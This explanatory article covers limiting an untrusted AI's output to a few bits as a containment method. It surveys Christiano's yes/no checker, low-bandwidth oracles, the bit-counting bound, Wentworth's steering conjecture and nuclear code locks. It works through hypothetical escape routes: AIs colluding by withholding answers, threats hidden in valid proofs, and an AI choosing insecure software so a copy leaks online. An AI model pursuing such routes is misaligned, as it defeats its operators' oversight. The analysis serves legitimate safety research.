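# How a few chosen bits can carry outsized consequences

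## Counting bits: the idea of limiting harm by limiting choice

Limiting an AI's output to a few bits is a proposed way of getting useful work out of a system nobody trusts. The proposal grew out of an idea in AI safety usually called boxing, in which engineers keep the AI on an isolated computer where it can affect the world only through its answers. Those answers can still be dangerous, since a capable enough system might shape them to mislead or recruit whoever reads them. Proponents of bit limits therefore restrict the answers as well. They count how many different messages the AI could send, keep that number small, and argue that a choice among few messages can do only limited harm. They do not try to read or improve the AI's motives.

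The argument has a precise mathematical statement and a very short proof. An obvious objection is that short messages have sometimes had enormous effects. How to reconcile the proof with those cases depends on exactly what one counts.

### What a bit measures

A bit is one choice between two equally available options. Picking one of eight envelopes takes three bits, because each choice halves the number left, from eight to four to two to one. In general, k bits are enough to pick one of 2^k options, so ten bits cover 1,024 options and thirty bits cover a little over a billion.

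The number of bits in a message measures how much choice the sender had, not how long the message is. The sender is whoever chooses the message (here, the untrusted AI), and the receiver is the person, program or institution that reads it and acts on it. A million-character file carries no bits of choice if the sender could not have sent any other file. A nod carries one bit if the only alternative was a shake of the head.

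Bits also measure how improbable a result is. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed taking the fraction of possible outcomes that the chooser ranks at least as high as the one achieved, then counting how many halvings produce that fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, getting the second best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, and a quarter is two halvings. *How to measure optimisation power* assigns 19.9 bits to a result so good that matching it would take a million random tries. The intuition behind bit limits is that ten bits of choice can produce a result that is at most ten bits improbable.

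### Certified answers and the menu

Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, described one version of the problem in two blog posts. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), he proposed running a dangerous AI under a form of encryption that lets a computer run a program without revealing anything about it. If the encryption holds, the AI's only detectable effect on the outside world is an answer that has passed an automatic check.

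A certified output is an answer that people use only after an independent check shows it meets a stated specification. Mathematical proof is the clearest example, because a proof can be checked mechanically even when finding it is very hard. Mathematicians now routinely check proofs with Lean, a programming language whose small core program verifies every step. The central caveat in the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* is that Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement captures what anyone meant. The lecture gives the example of a theorem named as if it proved that primes are odd, but which assumes that the prime in question equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and Lean accepts the proof.

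Even a correctly written specification will usually accept many different answers, and Christiano pointed out that an AI can influence people by choosing which one to give. His follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), gives two examples. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers, unproved at the time) might also encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. A checker that tests only whether the proof is valid or the predictions are correct would pass both.

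What matters, then, is the menu, meaning the set of messages the sender could have sent under all the restrictions placed on it. Certification shrinks the menu from all possible texts to the correct ones, but many can remain. A proof with two valid options at each of forty separate points has about a trillion valid versions, so an AI that picks one of them has chosen forty bits without lying.

The set of possible choices includes everything the receiver can notice, including when an answer arrives. If a reply could arrive in any of 600 distinguishable seconds, the timing alone would add more than nine bits. Christiano dealt with this by always releasing the result after exactly ten minutes.

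Another way to limit an AI's choices is to fix the list of possible outputs in advance. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described a low-bandwidth Oracle, an AI that only answers questions and must pick each answer from a fixed list. They assumed that at least one of all the outputs it could produce would lead to its release, and that it would find and use that output if allowed. Safety therefore depends entirely on keeping such outputs off the list. The designers either vet each entry or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The smallest useful list contains only yes and no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke judged it highly unlikely that either answer would set the AI free. They gave no figure for that likelihood, and their judgment covers only escape, not other harms. The method works best for questions whose interesting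 answers are short, because a proof or a design may run to millions of characters and nobody can list the candidates beforehand.

### Christiano's yes/no filter

In a follow-up post, Christiano tried to get long answers out through a channel that carries one bit at a time. He framed the problem as a story about a hostile genie in a bottle. The genie wants to destroy human civilization, but it cares more about being set free rather than destroyed, even if it is freed into another world from which it cannot affect this one. The bottle's owner decides whether to free or destroy the genie, and can conjure as many new genies as needed. In AI terms, each system has a designated reward that matters more to it than anything it could gain by harming people, and the operators start a fresh copy for every question.

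For each question, the AI gives a candidate answer to the checker, which tests it and shows the humans only whether it passed, not the answer itself. If it passed, the AI gets its reward, and if not, the humans destroy it. A false yes is impossible because the checker prints yes only when it has a valid answer. An AI that cannot find a solution therefore cannot affect the result. The AI can be dishonest only by withholding a valid answer, and if it does, it is destroyed.

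A standard trick from computer science lets the operators recover a solution by learning only whether solutions exist. They first ask for a solution of length 1, then length 2, and so on until the checker prints yes, which gives them the length. Then they recover the solution symbol by symbol, each time asking a new AI for a solution of that length with a particular beginning.

For example, suppose solutions are strings of 0s and 1s, and the valid ones that the AIs can find are 0110, 1001, 1011 and 010111. Requests for a solution of length 1, 2 or 3 fail, and a request for length 4 succeeds. The next four questions are about solutions of length 4. Is there one that begins with 0? Yes. Is there one that begins with 00? No, so the solution must begin with 01. Is there one that begins with 010? No, so it must begin with 011. Is 0110 itself valid? Yes. This takes eight questions for a four-symbol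 answer, and the general rate is two questions per symbol.

If every AI was honest, the result is the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions they could find. Only one string meets both conditions, and none of the AIs selected it for any other quality, so the sender has zero bits of choice. Christiano wrote that the genie had "exactly zero influence" over the solution, in a sense he called strong but difficult to formalize. Part of the difficulty is that the shortest solution the AIs can find may not be the shortest there is. A commenter, jimrandomh, explained that the checker already catches incorrect answers, so the worry is a correct answer with every other feature tuned against the reader. The procedure addresses this by removing every degree of freedom except correctness.

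Christiano also sketched a much faster version, in which the operators add random conditions instead of recovering the answer symbol by symbol. About half of all candidates satisfy each condition, so if there are N solutions, k conditions leave about N/2^k of them. The operators search for a k that is likely to leave only one solution, and can then safely let the AI output it in full. For a solution a trillion symbols long, he estimated that this would take about 80 questions, which is consistent with roughly 40 halvings to find the length and 40 more to find k. This version returns a random solution, whereas the slower one returns the alphabetically first.

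Even if all this worked, it would protect only against harm from the sender's choice. Christiano allowed that an ordinary, unselected solution might be disastrous by itself. If, as in his example, almost all cancer cures would also wipe out humanity, limiting the sender to zero bits of choice would not prevent the disaster.

### Why the scheme fails

The post now carries a note from its author saying "This scheme doesn't work at all." Commenters immediately saw that the problem was the incentives. Yudkowsky argued that the separate AIs could cooperate on a plan without any contact, because each can work out that the others face the same situation and reason the same way. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that one should think of all the AIs as making a single joint decision.

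In the toy case, suppose that 1011 is the string that would do harm. The AI asked for a solution beginning with 0 could supply 0110 but supplies nothing, so the checker prints no. The next request, for a solution beginning with 10, gets an honest yes. The AI asked for one beginning with 100 withholds 1001, and the AI asked for 1010 has no solution to give. By elimination, the operators arrive at 1011 and believe it is the alphabetically first solution. Two AIs have accepted destruction to bring this about, and the yes/no reports, some of them false by omission, together form a longer message than any single report.

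Christiano at first said the AIs would not accept it, because he assumed that each one cares about its own release above everything and that, by the time it must choose, nothing the others do can make up for losing that. Jimrandomh agreed that with those preferences, every AI does better if all are honest than if all collude. He thought the assumption was the weak spot, since an AI might, for instance, expect that taking over the world would let it undo its punishment in a way its makers had not foreseen.

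The defence also relies on a contested principle of rational choice. An AI following this principle reasons that staying silent can no longer benefit it, so it should answer. The same reasoning appears in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone, or take both the box and a smaller, visible sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. A player who reasons that the contents can no longer change takes both, and usually finds the box empty. Christiano rejected this reasoning in Newcomb's problem, and he conceded in an edit to the post that he therefore could not simply rely on it here. He needed a way to prove that a rational agent will take a given action, and he did not have one.

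Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, made the point more precise in 2012 with *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that values only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it therefore controls a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple agent asks for control, arguing that before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap control, because a 50% chance of 10^20 beats a 50% chance of 10^10. Dai left open whether the paperclip agent should agree. If it should, an AI in Christiano's scheme might likewise honour a bargain it would have made before working out whether it was one of those that had to be sacrificed. When Dai raised this with him, Christiano replied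 that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme did not work.

Nobody in this exchange showed that such AIs would collude, but the operators have no assurance that they won't. That is enough to defeat a scheme whose whole purpose was assurance. Only the claim of zero influence fails, though. One AI answering one question through a checker that prints yes or no at a fixed time still has at most two possible messages, whatever it wants and however it reasons.

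### The bit-counting bound

That last fact supports a guarantee with no assumption about motives in it. Take a menu of 2^k messages. For each message, consider the chance that harm follows if the receiver gets it. The baseline probability is the average of these chances, or in other words the chance of harm if someone drew the message at random from the menu. The bit-counting bound is the result that a sender who chooses k bits can raise the chance of harm to at most 2^k times the baseline probability. The proof is as follows:

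1. The most harmful message on the menu cannot have a higher chance of harm than all the messages' chances added together, because none of them is negative.
2. That sum equals the number of messages times their average, which is 2^k times the baseline probability.

The worst a hostile sender can do is send the most harmful message, so the bound covers every sender. The bound is tight when one message carries all the risk. If one of four messages carries a 4% chance of disaster and the others carry none, the baseline is 1% and a hostile sender can raise it to 4%. If each message carries a 1% chance, the sender can't raise the risk by choosing among them. The same argument works for expected damage instead of probability.

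For a baseline of one in a billion the numbers come out like this:

| Bits chosen | Messages on the menu | Highest possible chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 950 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | no limit (the formula gives more than 1) |

One in a billion is about one halved thirty times, so a sender who chooses thirty bits could raise the chance of harm from that baseline to certainty. Thirty bits allow about a billion different messages, and one of them could be certain to cause the harm while the average across all of them stays at one in a billion. The sender may still be harmless, but the bound is no evidence of that. Thirty bits is fewer than four characters in ordinary computer encoding, so for a paragraph of free prose the bound is useless unless the baseline is extremely small.

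Simon Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, used the same arithmetic to design a safeguard. Suppose a trillion answers would satisfy a request and a hundred of them are dangerous. The operators add a random condition that only one answer in a million meets, and reject any answer that fails it. About a million answers remain. The expected number of dangerous answers among them is a hundred divided by a million, so the chance that even one remains is at most 1 in 10,000. The bound gives the same figure, because the baseline is a hundred in a trillion and the AI now chooses among a million answers. The condition reduces the AI's choice from forty bits to twenty. The operators don't have to recognise a dangerous answer, but they do have to know roughly how rare such answers are.

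Everything therefore rests on the baseline, and nobody has a way of measuring it directly. It is an average over the menu actually on offer, so the harmlessness of random gibberish is no guide to it. Fischer's case for a low figure is that a plan for taking over the world is an incredibly difficult thing to devise, so such plans must be rare among acceptable answers by many orders of magnitude. A commenter on his post thought this had matters backwards. Insecurity is the normal condition of computer systems, on this view, and a large share of perfectly ordinary answers will leave some door open without anyone having planned it. The commenter then asked what a single bit could do, and imagined an AI that designs a cancer research project and has one free choice, between two respectable database programs. One of them has a history of weak default security. The AI picks that one, outsiders get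 in, and soon a copy of the AI itself is circulating on the internet. (Others in the thread disputed whether this really counts as one bit.)

The choice in that story was small, and the harm depended on the circumstances around it, which can be far more dangerous than a badly configured database. One bit can start a war if a commander has troops in position and orders to move on a yes. A random choice between yes and no would then start the war half the time, so the baseline is one half instead of one in a billion, and one chosen bit can double it to certainty.

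## What a short message needs from the world around it

The effect of a short message depends on both its content and the state of the world. A commander's "yes" won't start a war if it reaches an empty barracks. The sender selects one of the possible outcomes, but the energy, money or people needed to produce it come from elsewhere.

Leverage is the size of an effect relative to the number of bits that trigger it. High leverage requires a prepared mechanism, meaning something already in the world that produces a large effect when it gets the right message. For example, a button might open a thousand doors when pressed and shut them all when released. The person at the button has one bit of control, because whoever wired the doors together had already ruled out all but two arrangements. If the doors were independent, they could stand in 2^1000 arrangements, and choosing one would take a thousand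 bits.

Csaky (2026) proves a general version of this in *Prediction and Empowerment*. If the action and the circumstances together fix the outcome, the number of bits of control is the number of halvings that would cut the set of reachable outcomes down to one, however big or terrible those outcomes are. A sender who chooses k bits can therefore reach at most 2^k outcomes from any given state of the world, but each of them could be enormous.

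### Wentworth's conjecture

A sender that knows something about the world can choose its message better. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, conjectured that observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of steering, which he called optimization. The sender learns these observed bits, whereas a boxing proposal limits the bits that the sender chooses.

Wentworth measured steering by how many bits of information an outcome gives an onlooker about the sender's goal. The sender receives a random goal, written as a long string of coin flips, then observes some feature of the world and chooses an action based on both. The action and the feature together determine the outcome, perhaps with some added noise. The onlooker sees only the outcome and tries to work out the goal. The measure is zero if the sender has no influence on the outcome, whereas full control lets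 the sender encode the goal in it. This is the standard way of measuring the capacity of a communication channel, except that here the sender can see some of the noise in the channel and the receiver can't.

His first example has one hidden bit, one action bit and one outcome bit. The outcome is 0 if the hidden bit and the action match, and 1 if they differ (a rule known as XOR):

| Hidden bit | Action | Outcome |
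| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the hidden bit is a fair coin flip and the sender can't see it, the outcome is 50/50 whatever the sender does, so the sender can't steer it. A sender who sees the hidden bit can copy it to force a 0 or send the opposite to force a 1. Seeing one bit therefore gives the sender one bit of steering, which matches the conjecture.

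Then Wentworth found a counterexample. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. The sender submits a guess at the password along with a million-bit message. The channel outputs the message if the guess is right and only a zero if it is wrong. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2^50 of guessing it, and so steers about a billionth of a bit on average, while a sender who knows it steers the full million. Knowing the 50-bit password therefore multiplies the steering by 2^50, whereas the conjecture would have allowed it to add only 50 bits.

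The same arithmetic covers a sender who knows part of the password and guesses the rest:

| Password bits known | Average bits of steering per attempt |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about a billionth |
| 10 | about a millionth |
| 20 | about a thousandth |
| 30 | about 1 |
| 40 | about 1,000 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

Of the fifty bits, the last one learned is worth half a million bits of steering, and the first is worth about a billionth of a bit. A bit's value depends on when it is learned, not on which bit it is, since any of the fifty could come last.

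The password doesn't have to be long, either. In a smaller example from the same discussion, the sender transmits an n-bit number, and a hidden coin flip decides whether only even or only odd numbers get through. A sender who knows the result can always pick a number that will arrive, and loses only the one bit that determines whether it is even or odd. Without that knowledge, half the numbers are blocked, and the sender averages about n/2 bits. Observing one bit therefore nearly doubles the steering, and the absolute gain grows without limit as n increases.

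There is still a limit on the multiplier, at least for the chance of bringing about one particular outcome. A sender who lacks k bits can guess them at random and will be right one time in 2^k, so learning them can't raise its chance of success by more than a factor of 2^k. This is the factor in the bit-counting bound, and it has the same source. (Wentworth's measure is slightly less tidy. In the XOR example a guess is right half the time, yet steering goes from zero to one bit, because the onlooker can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.)

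The sender in the password example has to write a million-bit message, so its menu contains at least 2^1,000,000 messages. No designer who wanted to limit an AI to a few bits would offer such a menu, so the example doesn't directly refute bit limits. It becomes relevant to boxing if we change it so that something is already behind the lock and the password alone releases it. The sender then chooses only fifty bits and can't steer among more than 2^50 outcomes, but one of those outcomes is the release of whatever is there.

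### Leverage without a lock

To one reader, Wentworth's answer felt like a cheat. Locks do work this way, but the world as a whole doesn't seem to. If it did, a small gesture or formula would routinely have massive results, as in stories about magic. Information theorists have studied more ordinary channels and found that some give leverage and others don't.

*On Error Exponents of Encoder–Assisted Communication Systems* (Merhav, 2020) describes a case in which the conjecture's one-for-one exchange rate is exactly right. A helper sees the noise on a line before it strikes and describes it to the sender, but only at a limited rate. Lapidoth and Marti had proved that if the noise simply adds to the signal and follows a bell curve, R bits of help raise the line's capacity by exactly R. In their scheme, the helper uses all its bits to describe a tiny stretch of the noise very precisely. The sender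 subtracts that noise in advance, so the signal arrives almost clean over that stretch. Merhav found that the help is essentially equivalent to a separate, error-free channel that carries R bits. XOR is also a kind of addition, which wraps around at two, and this explains why Wentworth's toy example suggested a one-for-one rule.

When several senders share a line and interfere with each other, the benefit of a few shared bits depends on how the senders get them. If two senders exchange bits directly, the total capacity rises by at most the number of bits that the links between them can carry, according to *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014). If a third party who knows both messages instead sends each sender a little advice, the same paper shows that for some channels the gain is much larger than the amount of information shared. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user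 MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) proves that the ratio of gain to shared bits can grow without limit as the shared rate shrinks towards zero. Its examples include a standard model of several transmitters and one receiver with bell-curve noise. *Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Network Reliability?* (2016), by the same three researchers, shows that in some networks a negligible number of shared bits produces a gain that is not negligible.

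These channels could always have carried more information, but the senders lacked coordination, which takes very few bits to supply. Nobody designed the channels so that a short message would have a large effect, so the objection that such effects appear only in contrived examples doesn't hold. However, these results concern transmission rates, which are far removed from any disaster.

### Touchette and Lloyd's one-for-one limit

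A theorem from control theory looks at first like a proof of the conjecture that Wentworth refuted. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), showed that each bit a controller gathers about a system can reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could have managed without it. Entropy here means uncertainty about the system's state, in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of 2^n states has n bits of it. Their result compares a sighted controller, which observes the system before acting, with a blind one, which doesn't:

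reduction with observation ≤ best blind reduction + bits observed

The later proof, which Touchette and Lloyd gave in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, goes roughly like this:

1. Sort the possible starting states by the action that the sighted controller takes in response. Within each group it does the same thing whatever the state, so it is in effect a blind controller that starts with less uncertainty.
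2. Within each group, then, it can't reduce the uncertainty by more than the best blind controller could.
3. Knowing which group the system is in removes some uncertainty about the starting state. On average it removes exactly the number of bits observed.
4. Putting the groups back together can only add uncertainty at the end, so the total reduction is at most the best blind reduction plus the bits observed.

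Their simplest example is almost the same as Wentworth's. A controller can either leave a random bit alone or flip it, but it can't make the bit any less random without seeing it. If it can see the bit, it flips every 1 and leaves every 0. The result is then always 0, so observing one bit has removed one bit of uncertainty.

The password example doesn't break the theorem, mostly because of how Touchette and Lloyd define the best blind reduction. They let the blind controller start from whichever distribution of states suits it best, even if the sighted controller faces a different one. A five-bit game shows how much difference this makes. A computer holds a secret five-bit string and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer prints 00000, and if it is wrong, the computer prints one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the player has narrowed the secret to two equally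 likely strings, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A blind guess is wrong half the time, so the uncertainty about the printout is about 3.5 bits, an increase of 2.5. A player who sees one more bit knows the secret and can make the printout certain, which reduces the uncertainty by 1. When both players start from the same situation, that single bit makes a difference of about 3.5 bits.

The theorem still holds, because its blind player may start from a game in which the secret is already known. That player always guesses right, and uncertainty starts and stays at zero, so the blind baseline is a reduction of zero bits. With one bit observed, the theorem permits a reduction of one bit, which the sighted player achieves.

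The same thing happens with the password on a larger scale. Suppose the right password lets the controller overwrite a million random bits. In the blind controller's most favourable world, the password it was going to type anyway is correct, so it removes a million bits of uncertainty without observing anything. The baseline is therefore at least a million bits, and fifty observed bits raise the ceiling to at least 1,000,050. Wentworth compared two senders in the same situation and so counted all of the improvement as a gain from knowledge, whereas Touchette and Lloyd attribute nearly all of it to the system being controlled.

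The two results also measure different things. Entropy reduction depends on how narrow the range of final states is, whether or not anyone could have chosen a different one. Touchette and Lloyd give a hand brake as an example of a control that works without observing anything. It brings cars travelling at many different speeds to rest, which removes a lot of uncertainty, but the driver has very little choice of final state. Steering in Wentworth's sense requires that choice. Neither quantity measures harm. If war and peace are equally likely, determining which one happens removes exactly one bit of entropy.

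Attempts to restate the theorem in terms of goals instead of entropy have again used too generous a baseline. If the blind controller can assume any starting state, it can assume one in which the password is whatever it is about to type. The restated theorem then shows only that no controller can do better than one that knows the password, which is true but useless. A recent variant avoids this by comparing a policy with one that has less information in the same world, but it needs a correction term that the original theorem doesn't.

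### A world made of one tape

A follow-up post, begun as an attempt to disprove Wentworth's counterexample, accepts it with conditions. The post models the world as a tape of bits. Some stretches of the tape hold the sender's action, the feature the sender observes and the target the sender wants to change. The laws of nature are a fixed series of operations on the tape, and every operation must be reversible because the microscopic laws of physics don't destroy information.

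A lock-like rule in this world compares one bit of the action with one bit of the observed feature, and if they are equal, it swaps another bit of the action into the target. It has to swap because copying would destroy information by overwriting the target's old value. Suppose the only basic operation exchanges two bits when a third bit is 1. The rule then takes three operations and needs two spare bits with known starting values, one 0 and one 1, which the post calls fuel. Afterwards the fuel bits are effectively random, so they can't be used as fuel again. The tape as a whole has lost no information, but the useful order is gone. The amount of fuel needed depends on the basic operations. With an operation that acts on four bits at a time, the same rule takes one step and no fuel.

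The sender also has to know the rule. Specifying an operation means naming the positions on the tape it acts on, and in a world of a billion bits each position takes about 30 bits to name. If moving a single bit into place takes three operations with three positions each, the sender needs about 270 bits of knowledge. Moving a million bits with the four-position operation would take about 120 million bits of knowledge if you listed every step. Counted this way, the knowledge required always exceeds the steering it makes possible, so there is no leverage.

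But the million steps are all alike, so about 140 bits are enough to describe what to do at the first position and specify that it be repeated a million times. So few bits can have such a large effect because the steps are regular. Real laws of nature are the same everywhere and at all times, so someone who has learned one in compressed form can use it over and over.

Readers of Wentworth's answer had argued about a real case of this, the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives. Knowing which catalyst to use takes few bits, and the output is vast. The tape model's author replied that a chemist also has to know that a particular tank contains the right ingredients at the right purity, and that this second kind of knowledge grows roughly in proportion to the output, so a large output takes many bits even when the recipe is short.

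Finally, the model lets a fraction u of the operations be unknown to the sender. Suppose n of the tape's N bits matter to the sender's plan. Each unknown operation has about an n/N chance of hitting one of them, so the number still intact after t operations decays as e^(−ut/N). If the tape has a billion bits and a tenth of the operations are unknown, half of the bits that matter have been disturbed after about seven billion operations. Touchette and Lloyd found a related requirement in chaotic systems. If small errors at least double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller has to gather at least one new bit per step just to hold the system where it is. So a mechanism waiting for its message tends to drift away from the state the sender knew.

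### Can a sender use what it unlocks?

Some researchers would contain an AI by limiting what it can learn about the outside world, rather than what it can output, as ordinary bit limits do. They call this input boxing. They reason from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem that any harmful action requires a certain amount of information about the world, so an AI with less than that amount can't carry out the action, however intelligent it is.

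The password example is an obvious problem for the argument for input boxing. The reply is that a password is useful only because it lets the sender gather or unlock more information, which an input-boxed AI by assumption can't do. What the AI can do at any moment depends on the password and what it already knew. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes the original limit as applying to a single round of observing and acting, and adds that later work extended it to repeated rounds. Over many rounds, a password that opens up new sources of information is useful again and again, and input boxing would prevent this.

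I think the reply is right for the example as Wentworth built it. The sender still has to fill a million-bit message, and it can only fill it with noise if it knows nothing about what the channel controls. But the reply fails when the contents are already behind the lock or the recipients already have the plan, because the sender then doesn't need to follow up. The argument also implies that an AI without enough information cannot succeed, but each missing bit only halves its chance of guessing correctly. An AI that is ten bits short still has about one chance in a thousand.

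Keeping information out is also hard in practice, as the proposal acknowledges. An AI may learn a great deal about the world in training, before anyone asks it a question. Even one low-resolution camera might pick up vibrations from nearby voices or the effects of magnetic fields. One of the proposal's suggestions is to let the AI act only on information at least 24 hours old, so that much of what it knows is already out of date.

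### Five requirements

For a short message to have a large effect that its sender intended, five things have to be in place.

1. Stored capacity. Something in the world must already hold the energy, money, skill or authority that the effect will use. One reader of Wentworth's post offered language models as an example: a small amount of further training turns a raw model into a good assistant because the abilities are already there. However cleverly the sender chooses, it can't get more out of the store than the store can supply.

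2. A rule linking message to effect. This can be wiring, a program, a law or a standing order. The rule also settles how many messages on the menu will work, and so how dangerous a random one would be. If a lock accepts one string out of 2^50, random messages are nearly harmless, which is far from true of a yes-or-no order to go to war.

3. A receiver that acts. A correct message has no effect if it reaches a person who ignores it or a machine with no power. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) proposes a measure of what it calls "bang-per-bit", which compares how much a piece of information helps a system to keep itself going with the energy cost of acquiring it. The answer can differ from one system to another, because they are not equally good at using what they know.

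4. A sender who knows the rule. It must also know whatever fact about the world the rule depends on, such as the current password. Without this knowledge the sender can set off the mechanism only by luck. The bit-counting bound already allows for a sender who knows everything, so ignorance can only make the real risk smaller than the bound.

5. No check or change in between. Csaky divides every interface into settings that the agent controls, such as the wording of a query, and conditions that belong to the environment, such as authorization, rate limits and human context. Defenders can often alter these conditions without understanding the message at all. They can require a second signature or impose a waiting period, or they can change the password after the sender has learned it. The troops may also simply have gone home.

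## Passwords and coordinates: naming one item among very many

A password and a map reference each identify one item among very many. An n-bit password is one of 2^n possible strings, and an n-bit map reference identifies one of 2^n places.

A multiplexer, a standard component in computer hardware, takes k address bits and 2^k stored values and outputs the value stored at that address. If the stored values are 0, 1, 1 and 0, the address 00 gives the first, 01 the second, 10 the third and 11 the fourth. Mathematicians call the same rule the address function. It has k + 2^k inputs, but reading k + 1 of them is enough to determine the output, because the address bits show which stored value to read next. With 20 address bits, that means reading 21 inputs out of 1,048,596.

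The address bits have far more influence than the stored ones. Suppose every input is a fair coin flip. Changing one address bit selects a different stored bit, so the output changes half the time. Changing one stored bit affects the output only if the address selects that bit, which with 20 address bits happens about once in a million times. One address bit therefore has about half a million times the influence of one stored bit. The stored values can also be much larger than a bit. If each is a whole book, 20 bits are enough to select one, but only from the 1,048,576 books already stored.

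A lock is an address function whose store holds something at only one address, as in Wentworth's password channel. For map coordinates, the store is the land and whatever lies on it.

### How a lock differs from a map

Someone who makes t different guesses at a randomly chosen n-bit key has a t/2^n chance of finding it, because all 2^n keys are equally likely. No strategy improves on this, since a wrong guess rules out only one key. Christiano's checker was much more informative, because the operators could ask how a solution began. If a forty-bit key could be checked that way, forty questions would reveal it one bit at a time, while guessing whole keys takes about half a trillion tries on average.

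The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, or 510 trillion square metres. That is slightly less than 2^49, so 49 bits are enough to name any one square metre. A receiver who already knows roughly where to look needs fewer:

| What the receiver already knows | Square metres left | Bits still needed (about) | Search time at one square metre per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
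| Nothing | 510 trillion | 49 | 16 million years |
| It is on land | 149 trillion | 47 | 4.7 million years |
| It is in a certain city of 100 square kilometres | 100 million | 27 | 3 years |
| It is on a certain football pitch | 7,000 | 13 | 2 hours |

The last column shows how much searching a coordinate saves. A million people could search the whole Earth in 16 years, so even the full 49 bits replace work that people could in principle do. Someone could also, in principle, open a lock that allows unlimited tries by testing every key. But if the lock shuts permanently after three wrong guesses, they can't find the key this way.

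An incomplete coordinate is also useful in a way that an incomplete key may not be. The first 39 of 49 bits can narrow a map search to about 1,000 square metres, which takes 17 minutes to cover, but on a 49-bit lock with three tries they leave 1,024 possible keys and about a 0.3% chance of getting in. So a designer who works out that a dangerous location takes 49 bits to name gains very little by allowing only 39, because the receiver can find the other ten by searching. The bit-counting bound accounts for this through its baseline, since a random 39-bit message is about a thousand times more likely to lead a diligent searcher to the spot than a random 49-bit message is to name it exactly.

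### Code locks on nuclear weapons

A Permissive Action Link, or PAL, is a code lock on a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) because it kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, sometimes under very light guard. At one airfield, American visitors found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and only one young American sentry to stop him from taking off. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces the solution to a switch invented at Sandia, a weapons laboratory. The switch sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a specific series of electrical pulses from outside. Sandia had wanted it as a safety device for demolition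 charges. A sensor can detect that a missile is in use from its acceleration, but demolition charges undergo nothing as distinctive. Harold Agnew, a physicist who toured the European bases with a congressional committee in December 1960, realised that the same switch could keep a weapon locked until someone sent the code. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO.

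Early PALs had a four-digit code, which is about 13 bits. A person making one try every ten seconds could go through all 10,000 codes in 28 hours, so a lock this simple depends heavily on guards or a limit on tries. Designers later added a limit, and on some models too many wrong codes disable the weapon. If a lock allows five tries, a guesser has a 1 in 2,000 chance against a four-digit code. One later type used six digits but accepted any of six codes, so five tries would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance. A still later type used twelve digits. If it also accepted six codes, the chance would be about 1 in 33 billion.

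These figures assume that the guesser has no information except the results of the tries. Stevens described how engineers took a prototype to a National Security Agency facility in Washington, and about two weeks of attempts to pick the code failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied, and after some experiments he found a way to pick it. The number of possible codes had not changed, but Kane no longer had to guess. Sandia later assigned people to attack its own designs, a practice it called blackhatting.

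The figures also apply only if someone chose the code at random. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reported that for years the launch code at American missile silos was eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that this story confuses PALs with other use-control systems. Whichever system it was, an eight-digit code provides about 27 bits of protection against someone who knows nothing about it, but none against someone who has heard that it is all zeros.

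Many American warheads also contain coded switches, called strong links, that are meant to stop a crash, fire or lightning strike from setting off the weapon. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that a strong link often requires a pattern of 24 events, and that most allow only one try. If each event has two possible values, there are 2^24 patterns, or about 17 million. Engineers choose patterns unlike anything nature tends to produce, so that the odds of an accidental match are far below one in a million.

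Only the baseline probability matters for an accident, because a lightning strike could produce the pattern only by chance. A person who knows the pattern can enter it, which raises the chance from 1 in 17 million to certainty, the largest increase the bit-counting bound allows. A strong link can therefore protect very well against fire but not at all against an informed saboteur, who has to be stopped by other means, such as a secret code. Stevens wrote that Sandia has always insisted on keeping safety features separate from those that prevent unauthorised use.

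### The meaning of AF

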